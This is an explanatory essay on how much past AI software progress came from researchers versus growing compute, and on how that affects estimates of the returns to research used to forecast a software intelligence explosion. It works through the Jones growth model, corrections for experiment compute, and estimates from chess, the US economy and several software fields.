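# How much of past AI software progress came from researchers, and how much from growing compute

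## What the returns to research measure and why forecasters need them

AI developers improve their systems by training with more computing power, or "compute", and by finding algorithms, data and training methods that achieve more with a given amount of compute. The second kind of improvement is called software progress. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, was largely a scaled-up GPT-2, so most of its advantage over GPT-2 came from compute. Software progress contributed a good deal to ChatGPT, which OpenAI made by tuning an existing model to hold a helpful conversation.

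Until recently people did nearly all the research behind such gains, but that is changing quickly. According to figures from the AI company Anthropic, cited in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), AI systems wrote a low single-digit percentage of the company's approved code in January 2025 and over 80% in May 2026. The share of its research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

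If AI systems did all of this research, better software would supply more and better AI researchers, who would then improve the software again. Forecasters call it a software intelligence explosion if this feedback loop keeps accelerating while the stock of hardware stays fixed. They focus on software because a lab can put an improved AI system to work on research almost immediately, whereas better chips take years of manufacturing and construction.

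Whether the loop would accelerate matters for both risk assessment and regulation. Researchers at METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, want to know how strong the loop is because their risk assessments depend on how capable future systems will be, and they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson point out that most proposals for governing AI work through hardware, for instance by requiring safety tests above some threshold of training compute. Fast software progress would make such thresholds obsolete.

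Forecasters judge the loop by the returns to research, or r, which is the number of times software doubles each time the cumulative research input doubles.

### Measuring software, and two uses of compute

Researchers usually measure software by fixing a level of performance and asking how much compute a developer needs to reach it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines the level of software, A, as the inverse of that amount. By its figures, algorithmic progress cut the training compute needed to match GPT-2's accuracy at predicting text by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, so A rose 700-fold on this measure. The measure misses some advances, such as a model doing something no earlier model could do with any amount of compute, because there is no earlier compute requirement to compare with.

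Growth rates in this literature are mostly in natural logarithms. A rate of g a year means multiplication by e^g each year, so 1.1 a year is about a threefold rise (not a 110% rise), and 0.69 a year is a doubling. OpenAI plans to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* by the research group Epoch AI. That is a growth rate of about 1.1. The 700-fold rise in A over seven years is about 0.94 a year, or 2.5-fold annually. Logarithmic rates are convenient because dividing one by another gives the number of times one quantity doubles for each doubling of the other. If software grows at 1.0 a year and research effort at 0.5, software doubles twice each time effort doubles.

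Training compute is the computation used in the final training run, which produces a released model. Experiment compute is the computation researchers use to test ideas, most of which never reach a product. Experiment compute is much larger. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million, roughly 10%, went to the final training runs of released models such as GPT-4.5. The rest went to scaling experiments, basic research, generating synthetic training data and other development work. Not all of that work tests ideas in a strict sense, so experiments accounted for at most about 90% of the spending.

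The distinction matters because A excludes growth in training compute, at least to a first approximation, but not the effects of growth in experiment compute. A compares models at equal performance, so using more training compute does not count as software progress. Using more compute for experiments, however, may have helped produce the rise in A.

A third use of compute is running AI systems that do research. This use was probably small for most of the period that forecasters study, but it is now growing fast. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's statement in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. In a fully automated lab, this compute would supply the research labor.

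### The Jones law of motion

The standard model of how research turns into progress comes from the economist Charles Jones, who proposed it in 1995 to explain the growth of whole economies. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* applies it to software in this form:

growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × E^λ

E is research effort, meaning the inputs to research at a given moment. θ (theta) is a constant that sets the overall speed but doesn't affect whether progress speeds up or slows down, which depends on the other two symbols.

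λ (lambda) measures how far parallel effort adds up. If λ is 1, twice the effort gives twice the rate of progress. If λ is 0.5, a lab needs four times the effort to double the rate, because people duplicate one another's work or have to wait for one another's results.

β (beta) measures how fast improvements get harder to find. If β is 1, then once software is twice as good, the same effort yields only half the growth rate. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives examples of easy gains that AI research has already used up, among them deleting duplicated text from training data scraped off the web and correcting the balance between the size of a model and the amount of data it trains on. Nobody can make either discovery again.

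The returns to research are the ratio r = λ/β, which determines how much effort has to rise to keep software growing at a constant rate. Each time A doubles, A^(−β) shrinks by a factor of 2^β, so E^λ has to grow by the same factor to make up for it. With λ at 0.5 and β at 1, effort must quadruple each time software doubles. That is two doublings of input for one doubling of output, so r is 0.5. In the long run, a lab that permanently doubles its research effort has software 2^r times as good as it would otherwise have had.

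### What changes when AI does the research

With human researchers, E grows only as fast as labs can hire, and r says nothing dramatic: a low value means that progress costs more people. Full automation changes this, because effort then depends on A itself. On a fixed stock of hardware, software that is twice as efficient lets a lab run twice as many AI researchers. Epoch AI writes this as E = cA, where c is the amount of compute that runs them. With cA in place of E, the law becomes

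growth rate of A = θ × c^λ × A^(λ−β)

and everything turns on the sign of λ − β. If λ is larger than β, so that r is above 1, the growth rate rises as software improves, and progress accelerates. If r is below 1, the growth rate falls. At exactly 1 the two forces cancel and software grows at a steady exponential rate.

Eth and Davidson illustrate the mechanism with a toy example that needs no algebra. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and papers are the only source of progress. The first two papers double efficiency, so the same hardware can then run two AI researchers, then four after the next doubling, and so on. The pace of progress depends on how many papers each further doubling takes. They compare a case where each doubling needs three times as many papers as the one before with a case where it needs only one and a half times as many.

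| Efficiency doubling | AI researchers at work | Papers needed (tripling) | Months taken | Papers needed (1.5 times) | Months taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| Fourth | 8 | 54 | 6.75 | 6.75 | 0.8 |

When the number of papers needed triples with each doubling of software, the workforce only doubles, so each doubling takes 1.5 times as long as the last. This corresponds to an r of about 0.63. When the number of papers needed grows by half, the workforce grows faster than the task, so each doubling takes three quarters as long as the last, and r is about 1.71. The times in the final column shrink so quickly that they never sum to more than eight months, however many doublings one adds. Taken literally, this means software would become infinitely good within eight months. If the number of papers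 needed had doubled each time (2, 4, 8), every doubling would have taken two months.

Improvements get harder to find in both cases, so diminishing returns rule out an explosion only if the difficulty rises faster than the workforce grows.

Software can still improve a lot when r is below 1. Eth and Davidson assume that a fully automated lab starts with a software doubling time of one month. With r at 0.7, each doubling takes about 35% longer than the last, yet software improves roughly 30-fold in a bit under a year before the slowdown has much effect. With r at 3, the second doubling takes 19 days, the third 12 and the fourth under 8. These figures assume that λ is 1. The value of r determines only whether doublings get shorter or longer, and how quickly they do so depends on the gap between λ and β. A λ of 1 with a β of 0.5 shortens each doubling by 29%, whereas a λ of 0.5 with a β of 0.25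 shortens it by 16%, although r is 2 in both cases.

Eth and Davidson expect r to fall as software approaches physical limits, and an explosion would end once r dropped below 1. It is unclear how much progress would come first. The model may also be unreliable well before software reaches those limits. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, note that Jones built it for economies in which researchers and productivity grow by a few percent a year, and that it contains no cap on how much research can happen in parallel. With unlimited researchers, it predicts unlimited progress in five minutes, but in reality the researchers would still have to wait for experiments to finish.

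The step from A to E is also shaky. In a model that counts researchers, enough weak ones equal a strong one, but Tadepalli finds it implausible that any number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. It is also unclear what A should measure. The number of AI researchers that a lab can run depends on how much compute it takes to *run* a model, but as Chan and colleagues point out, existing estimates of r for AI research use the compute needed to *train* one. It is unknown whether the returns are similar. Because of these problems, the true value of r could be higher or lower than estimated, so the threshold of 1 is best treated as a rough guide.

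### Reading r off the past

No fully automated lab exists in which to observe r, so forecasters infer it from history. If software (A) and research effort (E) have both grown at steady rates, r is the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of E. Deciding what to count as effort is harder. Forecasters have mostly counted researchers or their papers, which would be harmless if researchers had been the only growing input, or if experiments made no difference to the results.

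Neither is true. By Ho and Whitfill's figures, OpenAI's staff grew about 2.3-fold a year after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, while its spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year. Forecasters want to predict a quite different scenario. In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, software progress has two inputs, thinking work and compute for experiments. Thinking work grows in proportion to the level of software, while compute for experiments stays fixed.

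The estimate comes from years in which labor and compute both grew, but forecasters apply it to a future in which only labor grows. Two accounts of the past decade fit a record in which staff, compute and software all rose together. In one, researchers found the improvements and would have found nearly all of them with a fixed supply of chips. In the other, ideas were plentiful, and progress was limited by how fast labs could run the experiments that separate good ideas from bad ones. The accounts differ only in what they imply for the case forecasters care about, in which compute stops growing.

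The researchers who produce the estimates acknowledge this. Epoch AI observed that hardware and software have historically improved at similarly rapid rates, perhaps because better hardware let researchers explore more complex ideas, and it did not treat its own estimates as strong evidence for an explosion. Chan and colleagues note that if rising compute produced some of the gains, or made them possible, then past data overstate what r would be with compute fixed. Larger training runs may also have helped. The transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, gives large gains at high training compute and relatively small ones at low compute, so some of the measured software progress might have been worth little on older hardware. Eth and Davidson raise a similar worry, that researchers may have been finding the easy improvements at each new scale of hardware, and that these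 would run out once the scale stopped growing.

They reply that better software reduces the compute each experiment needs, so a fixed stock of chips can run more experiments each year. If progress ever allowed someone to train a model the size of GPT-3 on a laptop, every researcher with a laptop could run experiments at that size. Labs can also learn from small tests, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. But this argument works only if small experiments stay informative. If useful experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs, better software makes both more efficient by the same proportion, and a lab can run no more frontier-scale tests than before.

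How far r falls when compute is held fixed therefore depends on how much of past research effort came from experiment compute, and on how well extra thinking can replace missing experiments. In the pessimistic case, thinking substitutes so poorly for experiments that a fixed stock of compute caps research effort, however many AI researchers a lab runs, as Whitfill and Wu show in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025).

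## How leaving out compute inflates the return to labor

People suspected that better hardware lay behind better algorithms long before anyone estimated r for language models. In *Why Does Hardware Grow Like Algorithms?* (2013), the economist Robin Hanson noted that computer hardware had become about a million times cheaper in four decades, and that algorithms seemed to have improved at a comparable rate. For example, calculations for one production-planning problem became 43 million times faster over 15 years, a factor of about 1,000 from faster processors and about 43,000 from better algorithms. Hanson found the similar rates odd because large companies develop chips in coordinated research departments, whereas many small groups develop algorithms and copy from one another.

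In one explanation, which roughly fitted what Hanson had heard about how people design algorithms, there are always plenty of decent ideas for better algorithms, but most are hard to explore on limited hardware. Better hardware lets people try more of them, and some beat the best existing algorithm. Hanson later added that people might already know the better algorithm, but it has too much overhead to be worth using on a small machine. If hardware drives algorithmic progress in these ways, that progress should slow when hardware progress does. Hanson also inferred that self-improving algorithms would then be less likely to make huge gains.

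The same issue came up when researchers began to measure progress in AI software. In 2020 a group at OpenAI measured how much compute leading image-recognition models from various years since 2012 needed to match AlexNet, the best model of 2012. The requirement fell about 44-fold in seven years, according to *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now* (johnswentworth, 2023). Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* later attributed roughly 45% of the progress in image classification to more compute, 45% to better algorithms and 10% to more data.

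The 45% credited to compute covers only the compute that trained the models in the comparison. The calculation takes each year's algorithms as given and leaves out the chips that researchers used to find them, so it doesn't show that progress would have run at about half speed if compute had stopped growing. In the online discussion of the result, critics objected that compute *causes* algorithmic progress, because nobody could have found the good algorithms without a lot of trial and error on real machines. If so, part of the share credited to algorithms belongs to compute as well. Others replied that most algorithmic discoveries come from many small runs, so a ban on very large runs would barely slow them. That may be right, but it concerns only the size of each run, and a lab that does thousands of small experiments still runs short of chips if its stock never grows.

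Estimates of r have the same weakness. Epoch AI warned in 2024 that the simple model of a software explosion assumes that thinking alone drives progress. If experiments also matter, and better software does little to reduce the computation they need, the model overstates the chance of an explosion. A year later, Eth and Davidson used judgment rather than a formula to lower their best guess for r from about 1–4 to about 0.5–2 to allow for fixed hardware.

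"Returns to research" can mean different things. Chan and colleagues define r as the labor return, the number of times software doubles when labor doubles and experiment compute stays the same, because the feedback loop they study runs on a roughly constant stock of compute. Economists who measured returns in other industries often counted research spending in dollars, which pays for equipment as well as people. For software, the equivalent is a combined return, the number of times software doubles when labor and experiment compute both double. Dividing the growth of software by the growth in the number of researchers gives an uncorrected return, which generally equals neither of these.

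### The correction

To see how far apart these quantities are, suppose that research effort E combines experiment compute K and research labor L as follows:

E = K^ε × L^(1−ε)

The exponent ε (epsilon) is the compute elasticity, the percentage by which effort rises when a lab gets 1% more experiment compute and no more labor. With ε at 0.5, doubling either compute or labor alone multiplies effort by 1.41, and doubling both doubles effort. With ε at 0, only labor affects effort. In this form, which economists call Cobb-Douglas, each input has a fixed percentage effect, and a shortage of one never blocks progress completely.

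In the Jones law, the growth rate of software depends on A^(−β) × E^λ. For software to grow at a steady rate, the rise in E^λ has to cancel the fall in A^(−β) exactly. Writing gA, gK and gL for the growth rates of software, experiment compute and labor, this means

β × gA = λ × (ε × gK + (1−ε) × gL)

The expression in brackets is the growth rate of effort, an average of the two inputs' growth rates weighted by their exponents. Rearranging gives the combined return:

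combined return = λ/β = gA / (ε × gK + (1−ε) × gL)

When experiment compute stops growing, only the labor part of effort can still rise. Doubling labor then multiplies effort by 2^(1−ε), which is less than 2, so

labor return = (1−ε) × gA / (ε × gK + (1−ε) × gL)

A small rearrangement shows how this relates to the uncorrected return, gA/gL:

labor return = (gA / gL) × [(1−ε) × gL / (ε × gK + (1−ε) × gL)]

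The fraction in square brackets is labor's share of the growth in research effort. So correcting the return means multiplying it by that share. If labor accounted for a third of the growth in effort, the labor return is a third of the uncorrected one.

The usual shortcut of leaving out compute would work if experiment compute had been flat over the period. Labor's share would then be 1, and the uncorrected return would equal the labor return, however important experiments were. The bias comes from growth in compute. If compute and labor had grown at the same rate, labor's share would be 1−ε. If compute grew faster, the share is smaller still. In Ho and Whitfill's figures for OpenAI after 2022, spending on compute grew faster than staff.

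The right correction also depends on how forecasters measure research input. A count of employees measures labor, but a count of published papers may track total effort E, because a paper usually reports experiments as well as thinking. Dividing software growth by the growth of E gives the combined return directly, so an estimate from papers may only need to be multiplied by 1−ε. Applying the full correction would then count the growth of compute twice.

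### A worked example

Suppose that software and experiment compute each grow about 3.3-fold a year (a log growth rate of 1.2), research labor grows about 1.8-fold (a log growth rate of 0.6), and ε is 0.5.

A forecaster who counts only researchers divides software growth of 1.2 a year by researcher growth of 0.6 and gets a return of 2.0, far above the threshold of 1. But research effort grew faster than the number of researchers, because compute grew too. Compute contributed 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6 to the growth in effort and labor contributed 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, for a total of 0.9 a year. The combined return to both inputs is therefore 1.2/0.9, or 1.33. With compute fixed, labor growth raises effort only half as fast as equal growth in both inputs would, so the return to labor is half of 1.33, or 0.67. The uncorrected return is three times as high because it credits labor with all the growth in effort,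 when labor supplied only a third.

The same history therefore gives a return to labor well above 1 or well below it, depending on what the forecaster assumes about experiments. The table holds the three growth rates fixed and varies only ε.

| Compute elasticity (ε) | Growth of research effort | Labor's share of input growth | Combined return | Labor return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 100% | 2.00 | 2.00 |
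| 0.2 | 0.72 | 67% | 1.67 | 1.33 |
| 1/3 | 0.80 | 50% | 1.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 33% | 1.33 | 0.67 |
| 2/3 | 1.00 | 20% | 1.20 | 0.40 |
| 0.8 | 1.08 | 11% | 1.11 | 0.22 |

The combined return stays above 1 in every row, because software grew at least as fast as either input. If chips kept multiplying alongside AI researchers, progress could accelerate even with a high ε. The labor return is much more sensitive and reaches 1 at an ε of one third. For other growth rates, the break-even value is

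ε = (gA − gL) / (gA − gL + gK)

The faster experiment compute grew, the smaller the ε needed to bring the labor return below 1. Compute in the example grew at 1.2 a year. If it had grown at 0.6, the break-even ε would be 0.5, and at 2.4 it would be 0.2.

Suppose λ is 1 and a fully automated lab completes its first doubling of software in one month. With the uncorrected return of 2.0, each doubling takes 29% less time than the last, and the lab completes ten doublings, a thousandfold improvement, in 3.3 months. With the labor return of 0.67, each doubling takes 19% more time than the last, and the same ten doublings take about two years.

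A published forecast by Chan and colleagues is similarly sensitive. They average earlier estimates to get a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, and leave out limits on compute and data for simplicity. With these values, the pace of progress rises tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation. If their λ and β describe total research effort, then fixing experiment compute replaces λ − β with λ × (1−ε) − β. For any ε above 0.28, that quantity is negative and progress would slow down instead. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that growing compute biases such estimates upward, but their headline calculation doesn't adjust for it.

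### Training compute can inflate the estimate too

The correction so far assumes that gA, the growth of software, is measured accurately. It may be overstated, because some algorithms give larger gains on larger training runs, as Hanson suspected. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compared transformers with LSTMs, an older type of network for processing text, at a range of sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with compute, whereas many other innovations gave about the same percentage gain at every size. Gundlach and colleagues could account for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency, most of which came from the switch to transformers. For small models, algorithms improved far more slowly than earlier estimates implied.

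Part of measured gA therefore depends on the growth of training compute, which would also stop if the stock of hardware were fixed. If 0.3 of the 1.2 in the worked example depends on it, software growth that doesn't require larger training runs is 0.9 a year, and the labor return drops from 0.67 to 0.5. This adjustment adds to the one for experiments, because it lowers the numerator of the formula, while the growth of experiment compute raises the denominator.

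It's unclear how much weight to put on this. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats such algorithms as only weak evidence that inferences from past progress are invalid, and says they could support an argument for or against a software intelligence explosion, depending on the rest of one's model.

### Why growth rates cannot reveal ε

We can't estimate ε from the same historical record if the inputs have grown at steady rates. Even a forecaster who knew gA, gK and gL perfectly would have one equation with two unknowns, λ/β and ε, so every row of the table above reproduces the same history exactly.

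That history is consistent with very different values of ε. If experiments hardly mattered and ε is 0.1, the combined return is 1.82 and the labor return is 1.64. If progress came mostly from chips and ε is 0.8, the returns are 1.11 and 0.22. In both cases, predicted software growth is 1.2 a year, which matches the observed rate every year. More years of data at the same growth rates would not show which value is right, because they only repeat the same equation.

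Their predictions diverge only when the growth rate of one input changes. If the growth of experiment compute fell from 1.2 to 0.6 while labor kept growing at 0.6, the first person would expect software growth to settle at about 1.09 a year, barely slower than before. The second would expect about 0.67, or a doubling each year instead of a tripling. Hanson was looking for this kind of change. Processors had stopped getting much faster at running steps in sequence but were still getting better at running many at once. So if better hardware drove progress in algorithms, that progress should have slowed for sequential algorithms and continued for parallel ones.

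Staff and compute have both kept rising in frontier AI, which makes their effects hard to separate. Small differences between years or between labs might help in principle, but the measurements are too coarse. For most areas of software, Epoch AI had only an average rate of progress over several years, which hides any fluctuations within that period. Even good yearly data would be hard to interpret, because labs buy more chips when they have promising ideas. Faster progress after an increase in spending may be partly due to the ideas that prompted the spending.

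So ε has to come from other evidence, such as how labs divide their budgets, what researchers expect would happen with less compute, or experiments that vary compute directly. Companies keep much of this information private. Chan and colleagues want policymakers to consider requiring companies to report it, including how they split research spending among people, compute for experiments, and compute for running AI systems that do research.

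### If better software makes experiments cheaper

Eth and Davidson reply that better software lets a lab run more experiments on the same chips. If so, experimentation can grow even while K stays fixed, and the correction might seem to no longer apply.

The model can include this effect. Put A × K, the stock of experiment compute multiplied by the efficiency of software, in place of K:

E = (A × K)^ε × L^(1−ε)

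In the worked example, experimentation in this sense grew at 1.2 + 1.2 = 2.4 a year, because the number of chips grew and better software let each chip do more. Effort grew at 0.5 × 2.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 1.5 a year. Dividing 1.2 by 1.5 gives a λ/β of 0.8. In a fully automated lab on fixed hardware, better software would increase the numbers of AI researchers and experiments in the same proportion, so effort would grow in proportion to A. The number to compare with the threshold of 1 is therefore 0.8, which is higher than 0.67 but still too low.

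This is not a coincidence of the chosen numbers. In the original version, the labor return exceeds 1 if

(1−ε) × gA > ε × gK + (1−ε) × gL

With experiments that need less compute, the condition is that gA exceeds ε × (gA + gK) + (1−ε) × gL. Subtracting ε × gA from both sides gives the same inequality as before. So under Cobb-Douglas, the reply moves the estimate closer to 1 but cannot move it to the other side.

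The forecast stays the same because better software was also reducing the compute each experiment needed in the past. Once a forecaster counts this benefit, past research effort turns out to have grown faster than it seemed, while the record of software progress is unchanged. The difficulty of finding new improvements must therefore have been rising faster too. With λ at 1, the β that fits the example rises from 0.75 to 1.25. The feedback from better software and the growing difficulty of research both become stronger by 0.5, so the two changes cancel, and each doubling in the automated lab still takes 19% longer than the last. The change from 0.67 to 0.8 comes only from counting research effort differently.

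Experiments that need less compute will make a real difference only if the future differs from the past in some way. Eth and Davidson suggest that an enormous AI workforce could remove bugs before an experiment starts, choose more carefully which experiments to run, stop each one as soon as the result is clear, and analyze the results in more depth. The formula already includes much of this, because adding labor while compute stays fixed means putting more thought into each experiment, and the exponent 1−ε measures the benefit. Adding a further bonus would count that benefit twice, unless AI researchers can save compute in ways that extra human researchers could not.

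A change in the kind of research, by contrast, would lower ε itself. Eth and Davidson suggest that labs might turn to work that needs less compute, such as prompting, fine-tuning and better tools for existing models, or even to designing AI systems explicitly, without training. Chan and colleagues add that some progress in algorithms requires no experiments. In the worked example, with λ and β unchanged, ε would have to fall from 0.5 to below 0.25 for the labor return to exceed 1. That is a large change, though perhaps not an impossible one if AI labor became abundant and chips did not. But labs presumably favor compute-heavy research because it works, and Eth and Davidson concede that working around a shortage of compute could lower r substantially.

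The opposite worry is that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs are informative, so better software would not relieve the shortage. Under Cobb-Douglas, this view can remove the need for the correction. If useful experiments always had to match the largest runs, and experiment compute grew only as fast as those runs did, then the number of useful experiments labs could run never grew. Researchers would have been the only growing input, and the uncorrected return of 2.0 would be right for a future in which both hardware and training runs stop growing. The need for large experiments therefore rules out an explosion only if extra thinking is also a poor substitute for missing experiments.

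### If the elasticity of substitution is not 1

Cobb-Douglas builds in a particular answer to how well thinking can replace experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which is 1 under Cobb-Douglas. Above 1, labor and compute are substitutes, so a lab with plenty of one can manage with little of the other. Below 1 they are complements, and the scarce input increasingly limits the result. A more general formula allows any of these cases:

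E = [α × K^ρ + (1−α) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where σ = 1/(1−ρ)

Here α is the weight on compute, and ρ (rho) is negative for complements and positive for substitutes. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* illustrates the formula with a ρ of −0.2, or a σ of about 0.83, which makes compute and labor only slightly worse substitutes than under Cobb-Douglas. But with compute fixed, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers could speed up software progress only about 30-fold.

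The cap arises because ρ is negative. As L grows without limit, L^ρ approaches zero, leaving only the term for compute. With equal weights on the two inputs, research effort can never exceed 0.5^(−5) = 32 times its starting level. The next table uses these weights to show how much research effort rises when labor multiplies and compute stays fixed.

| Labor multiplied by | Effort if σ = 0.83 | Effort if σ = 1 | Effort if σ = 1.25 |
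|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.8 times | 3.2 times | 3.6 times |
| 100 | 6.0 times | 10 times | 17 times |
| 1,000 | 10 times | 32 times | 96 times |
| 1,000,000 | 24 times | 1,000 times | about 42,000 times |
| Without limit | 32 times | no limit | no limit |

The three cases differ so little after a tenfold increase in labor that ordinary noise in the data could hide the difference, but they differ enormously after a millionfold increase. Historical data mostly cover modest changes in the balance between labor and compute, whereas full automation would shift that balance sharply. Frontier companies employ thousands of researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that if AI systems reached expert level at today's running costs, a single leading developer could already run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers.

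When σ is not 1, ε also changes with the balance between the inputs, so a value measured in the past may not hold after automation. Suppose ε is 0.5 when automation begins and the combined return is 1.33, as in the worked example. If σ is 0.83, a thousandfold increase in labor raises ε to 0.8 and cuts the labor return from 0.67 to 0.27, and the return falls towards zero as more labor is added. If σ is 1.25, ε falls as labor becomes abundant, and the labor return rises towards the combined return. It passes 1 once labor has grown about 243-fold relative to compute, which might happen almost immediately under full automation.

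If researchers and compute are complements, the reply about cheaper experiments also applies again. If better software multiplies both AI researchers and experiments, the two stay in balance on fixed hardware. Compute then no longer caps progress, and an explosion is possible if λ/β, estimated with cheaper experiments included, is above 1. At the growth rates of the worked example, that would again require the past value of ε to have been below one third. But if useful experiments have to grow in size along with the largest training runs, their number stays fixed while the number of AI researchers grows rapidly, and compute still caps progress. Chan and colleagues conclude from the limited data available that an explosion would not be possible in that case, but they consider it unclear whether experiments have to grow in this way.

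## Estimates from counts of researchers and papers

Most published values of r for software come from comparing a field's progress with its number of researchers or papers. The most detailed set is in *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024), which estimates r for a chess program, four other kinds of software and the US economy.

### How a count becomes an estimate

The efficiency of computer vision software, which interprets images, doubled about every nine months between 2012 and 2022, a log growth rate of 0.92 a year. To measure research input, Erdil and colleagues counted how many different people wrote papers that OpenAlex, a public database of research, lists under both computer vision and deep learning. That number nearly doubled each year, a log growth rate of about 0.64. Dividing 0.92 by 0.64 gives an r of about 1.45.

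The division is reliable only if software and the number of researchers have both settled into steady growth. A young field may improve quickly because it has many easy gains, then slow down even as more people join. Its average rate of improvement would then be higher than its researchers could sustain, and the estimate of r would be too high.

The alternative is to fit the Jones law to a series of measurements. The law has three unknown numbers (λ, β and θ), and each pair of successive measurements gives one equation. So a forecaster needs at least four measurements of the level of software, and many more if progress is noisy. For most kinds of software, nobody has such a series.

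### Chess, where the data are best

Stockfish is a free chess program with a public development record. Its developers measure improvements in Elo, the rating scale used for chess players, and have worked out how many Elo points extra computing time adds. Erdil and colleagues used this relationship to convert ratings into efficiency, counting about 99 points as a doubling of efficiency. This gave them 255 data points from roughly a decade of development.

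Contributors propose changes to the program's code, and a platform called Fishtest tests each change on many computers. The measure of research input was the number of tests completed per day. The best fit had a λ of 0.39 and a β of 0.48, so r was about 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. At these values, doubling the number of tests per day raises the pace of progress by about 31%. The estimate of r is slightly below the threshold of 1, but given the standard error, the true value could well be above 1.

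Dividing Stockfish's efficiency growth of 55% a year by the 23% annual growth in the number of tests gives an r of about 2.4, nearly three times the fitted value. If the fitted value is right, that growth in testing could sustain software growth of only about 19% a year in the long run. The rest of the 55% came from fast early progress that could not last. Nobody can check for the same problem in a field where the only available figure is an average over ten or twenty years.

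Epoch AI gives the chess estimate more weight than the other software estimates because the chess data are the best, though they are still not very strong. The link between tests and progress is statistically significant (p = 0.004), but when Erdil and colleagues fitted their model to the first 80% of the data, it predicted the rest only slightly better than a model in which testing made no difference. Contributors may also run more tests when they have promising ideas, and the researchers found no way to separate the effect of the tests from that of the ideas.

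A more basic problem is that 0.83 may not be the return to labor alone. Each Fishtest test is an experiment that needs both an idea and computing time, so if the number of tests tracks total research effort, 0.83 is the combined return to labor and compute. With a compute elasticity ε of 0.5, the return to labor would be half of that, or about 0.41.

Alternatively, the number of tests might track experiment compute alone, as it would if the developers put in the same amount of thought each year while testing expanded. In that case, the fitted λ measures only the benefit of extra compute, and under Cobb-Douglas the labor return is 0.83 × (1−ε)/ε. This is 1.9 if ε is 0.3, 0.83 if ε is 0.5, and 0.36 if ε is 0.7. So even before allowing for statistical error, the labor return in the best-measured case in the literature could be above or below 1.

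### The US economy

Besides the chess data, Erdil and colleagues had yearly figures for the US economy from 1948 to 2014, which the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues had compiled for *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). The output is total factor productivity, the part of economic output that growth in labor and capital doesn't explain. It grew 1.41% a year while research input grew 5.15%, and dividing the first rate by the second gives 0.27. Bloom and colleagues' estimate was 0.32, and the replication put r at about 0.25.

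These values are far below those for software, but the data barely support them. US productivity and the number of researchers rose together so closely (correlation 0.974) that 67 years of data contain about as much information on λ and β separately as three independent years would. Erdil and colleagues could not rule out that λ is zero, which would mean that the measured research input had no effect on productivity.

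The two kinds of estimate also measure research input differently. Bloom and colleagues divided national investment in intellectual property by the earnings of highly educated workers. The result is expressed as a number of researchers, but it includes any research spending on equipment. For most kinds of software, the input is a count of authors, which leaves equipment out. Uncounted compute may therefore explain part of the gap between software and the rest of the economy.

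### Four fields with one growth rate each

Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of software progress for computer vision and three other fields: reinforcement learning, which trains AI systems by trial and error; SAT solvers, which are programs that work out whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once; and linear programming, which finds the best plan under fixed limits, such as the cheapest way to meet a factory's orders.

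One growth rate cannot determine three unknown numbers, so they used Bayesian inference. They started with a wide range of possible values for λ and β, then gave more weight to the combinations that made the observed growth likely. Before they used the data, the middle 90% of their values for r ran from 0.03 to 37.5, with a median of 1. The table shows the estimates for each field after updating on its single growth rate, along with the growth in the number of authors that their figures imply.

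| Field | Period | Software doubled every | Growth in authors per year | r by division | Median r | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 9 months | 89% | 1.45 | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2015–2019 | 11 months | 58% | 1.66 | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
| SAT solvers | 1997–2018 | 2 years | 9% | 4.17 | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |
| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 8% | 1.51 | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |

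All four medians are above 1, and Eth and Davidson later used the vision figure of about 1.4 as the starting point for their estimate. But the medians add little to the divisions beside them, because Erdil and colleagues chose starting assumptions that made steady growth in both software and researchers the typical outcome. Under steady growth, r equals the result of the division. They warn that this choice strongly affected the results. One data point per field is also too little to test whether the Jones law describes that field.

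SAT solvers have the highest return in the table and the only 90% range that lies wholly above 1, but their rate of progress is the least directly measured of the four. Erdil and colleagues relied on a study which found that better algorithms had contributed at least as much as better hardware. They combined that finding with the usual two-year doubling time for hardware, and so gave software a doubling time of two years as well.

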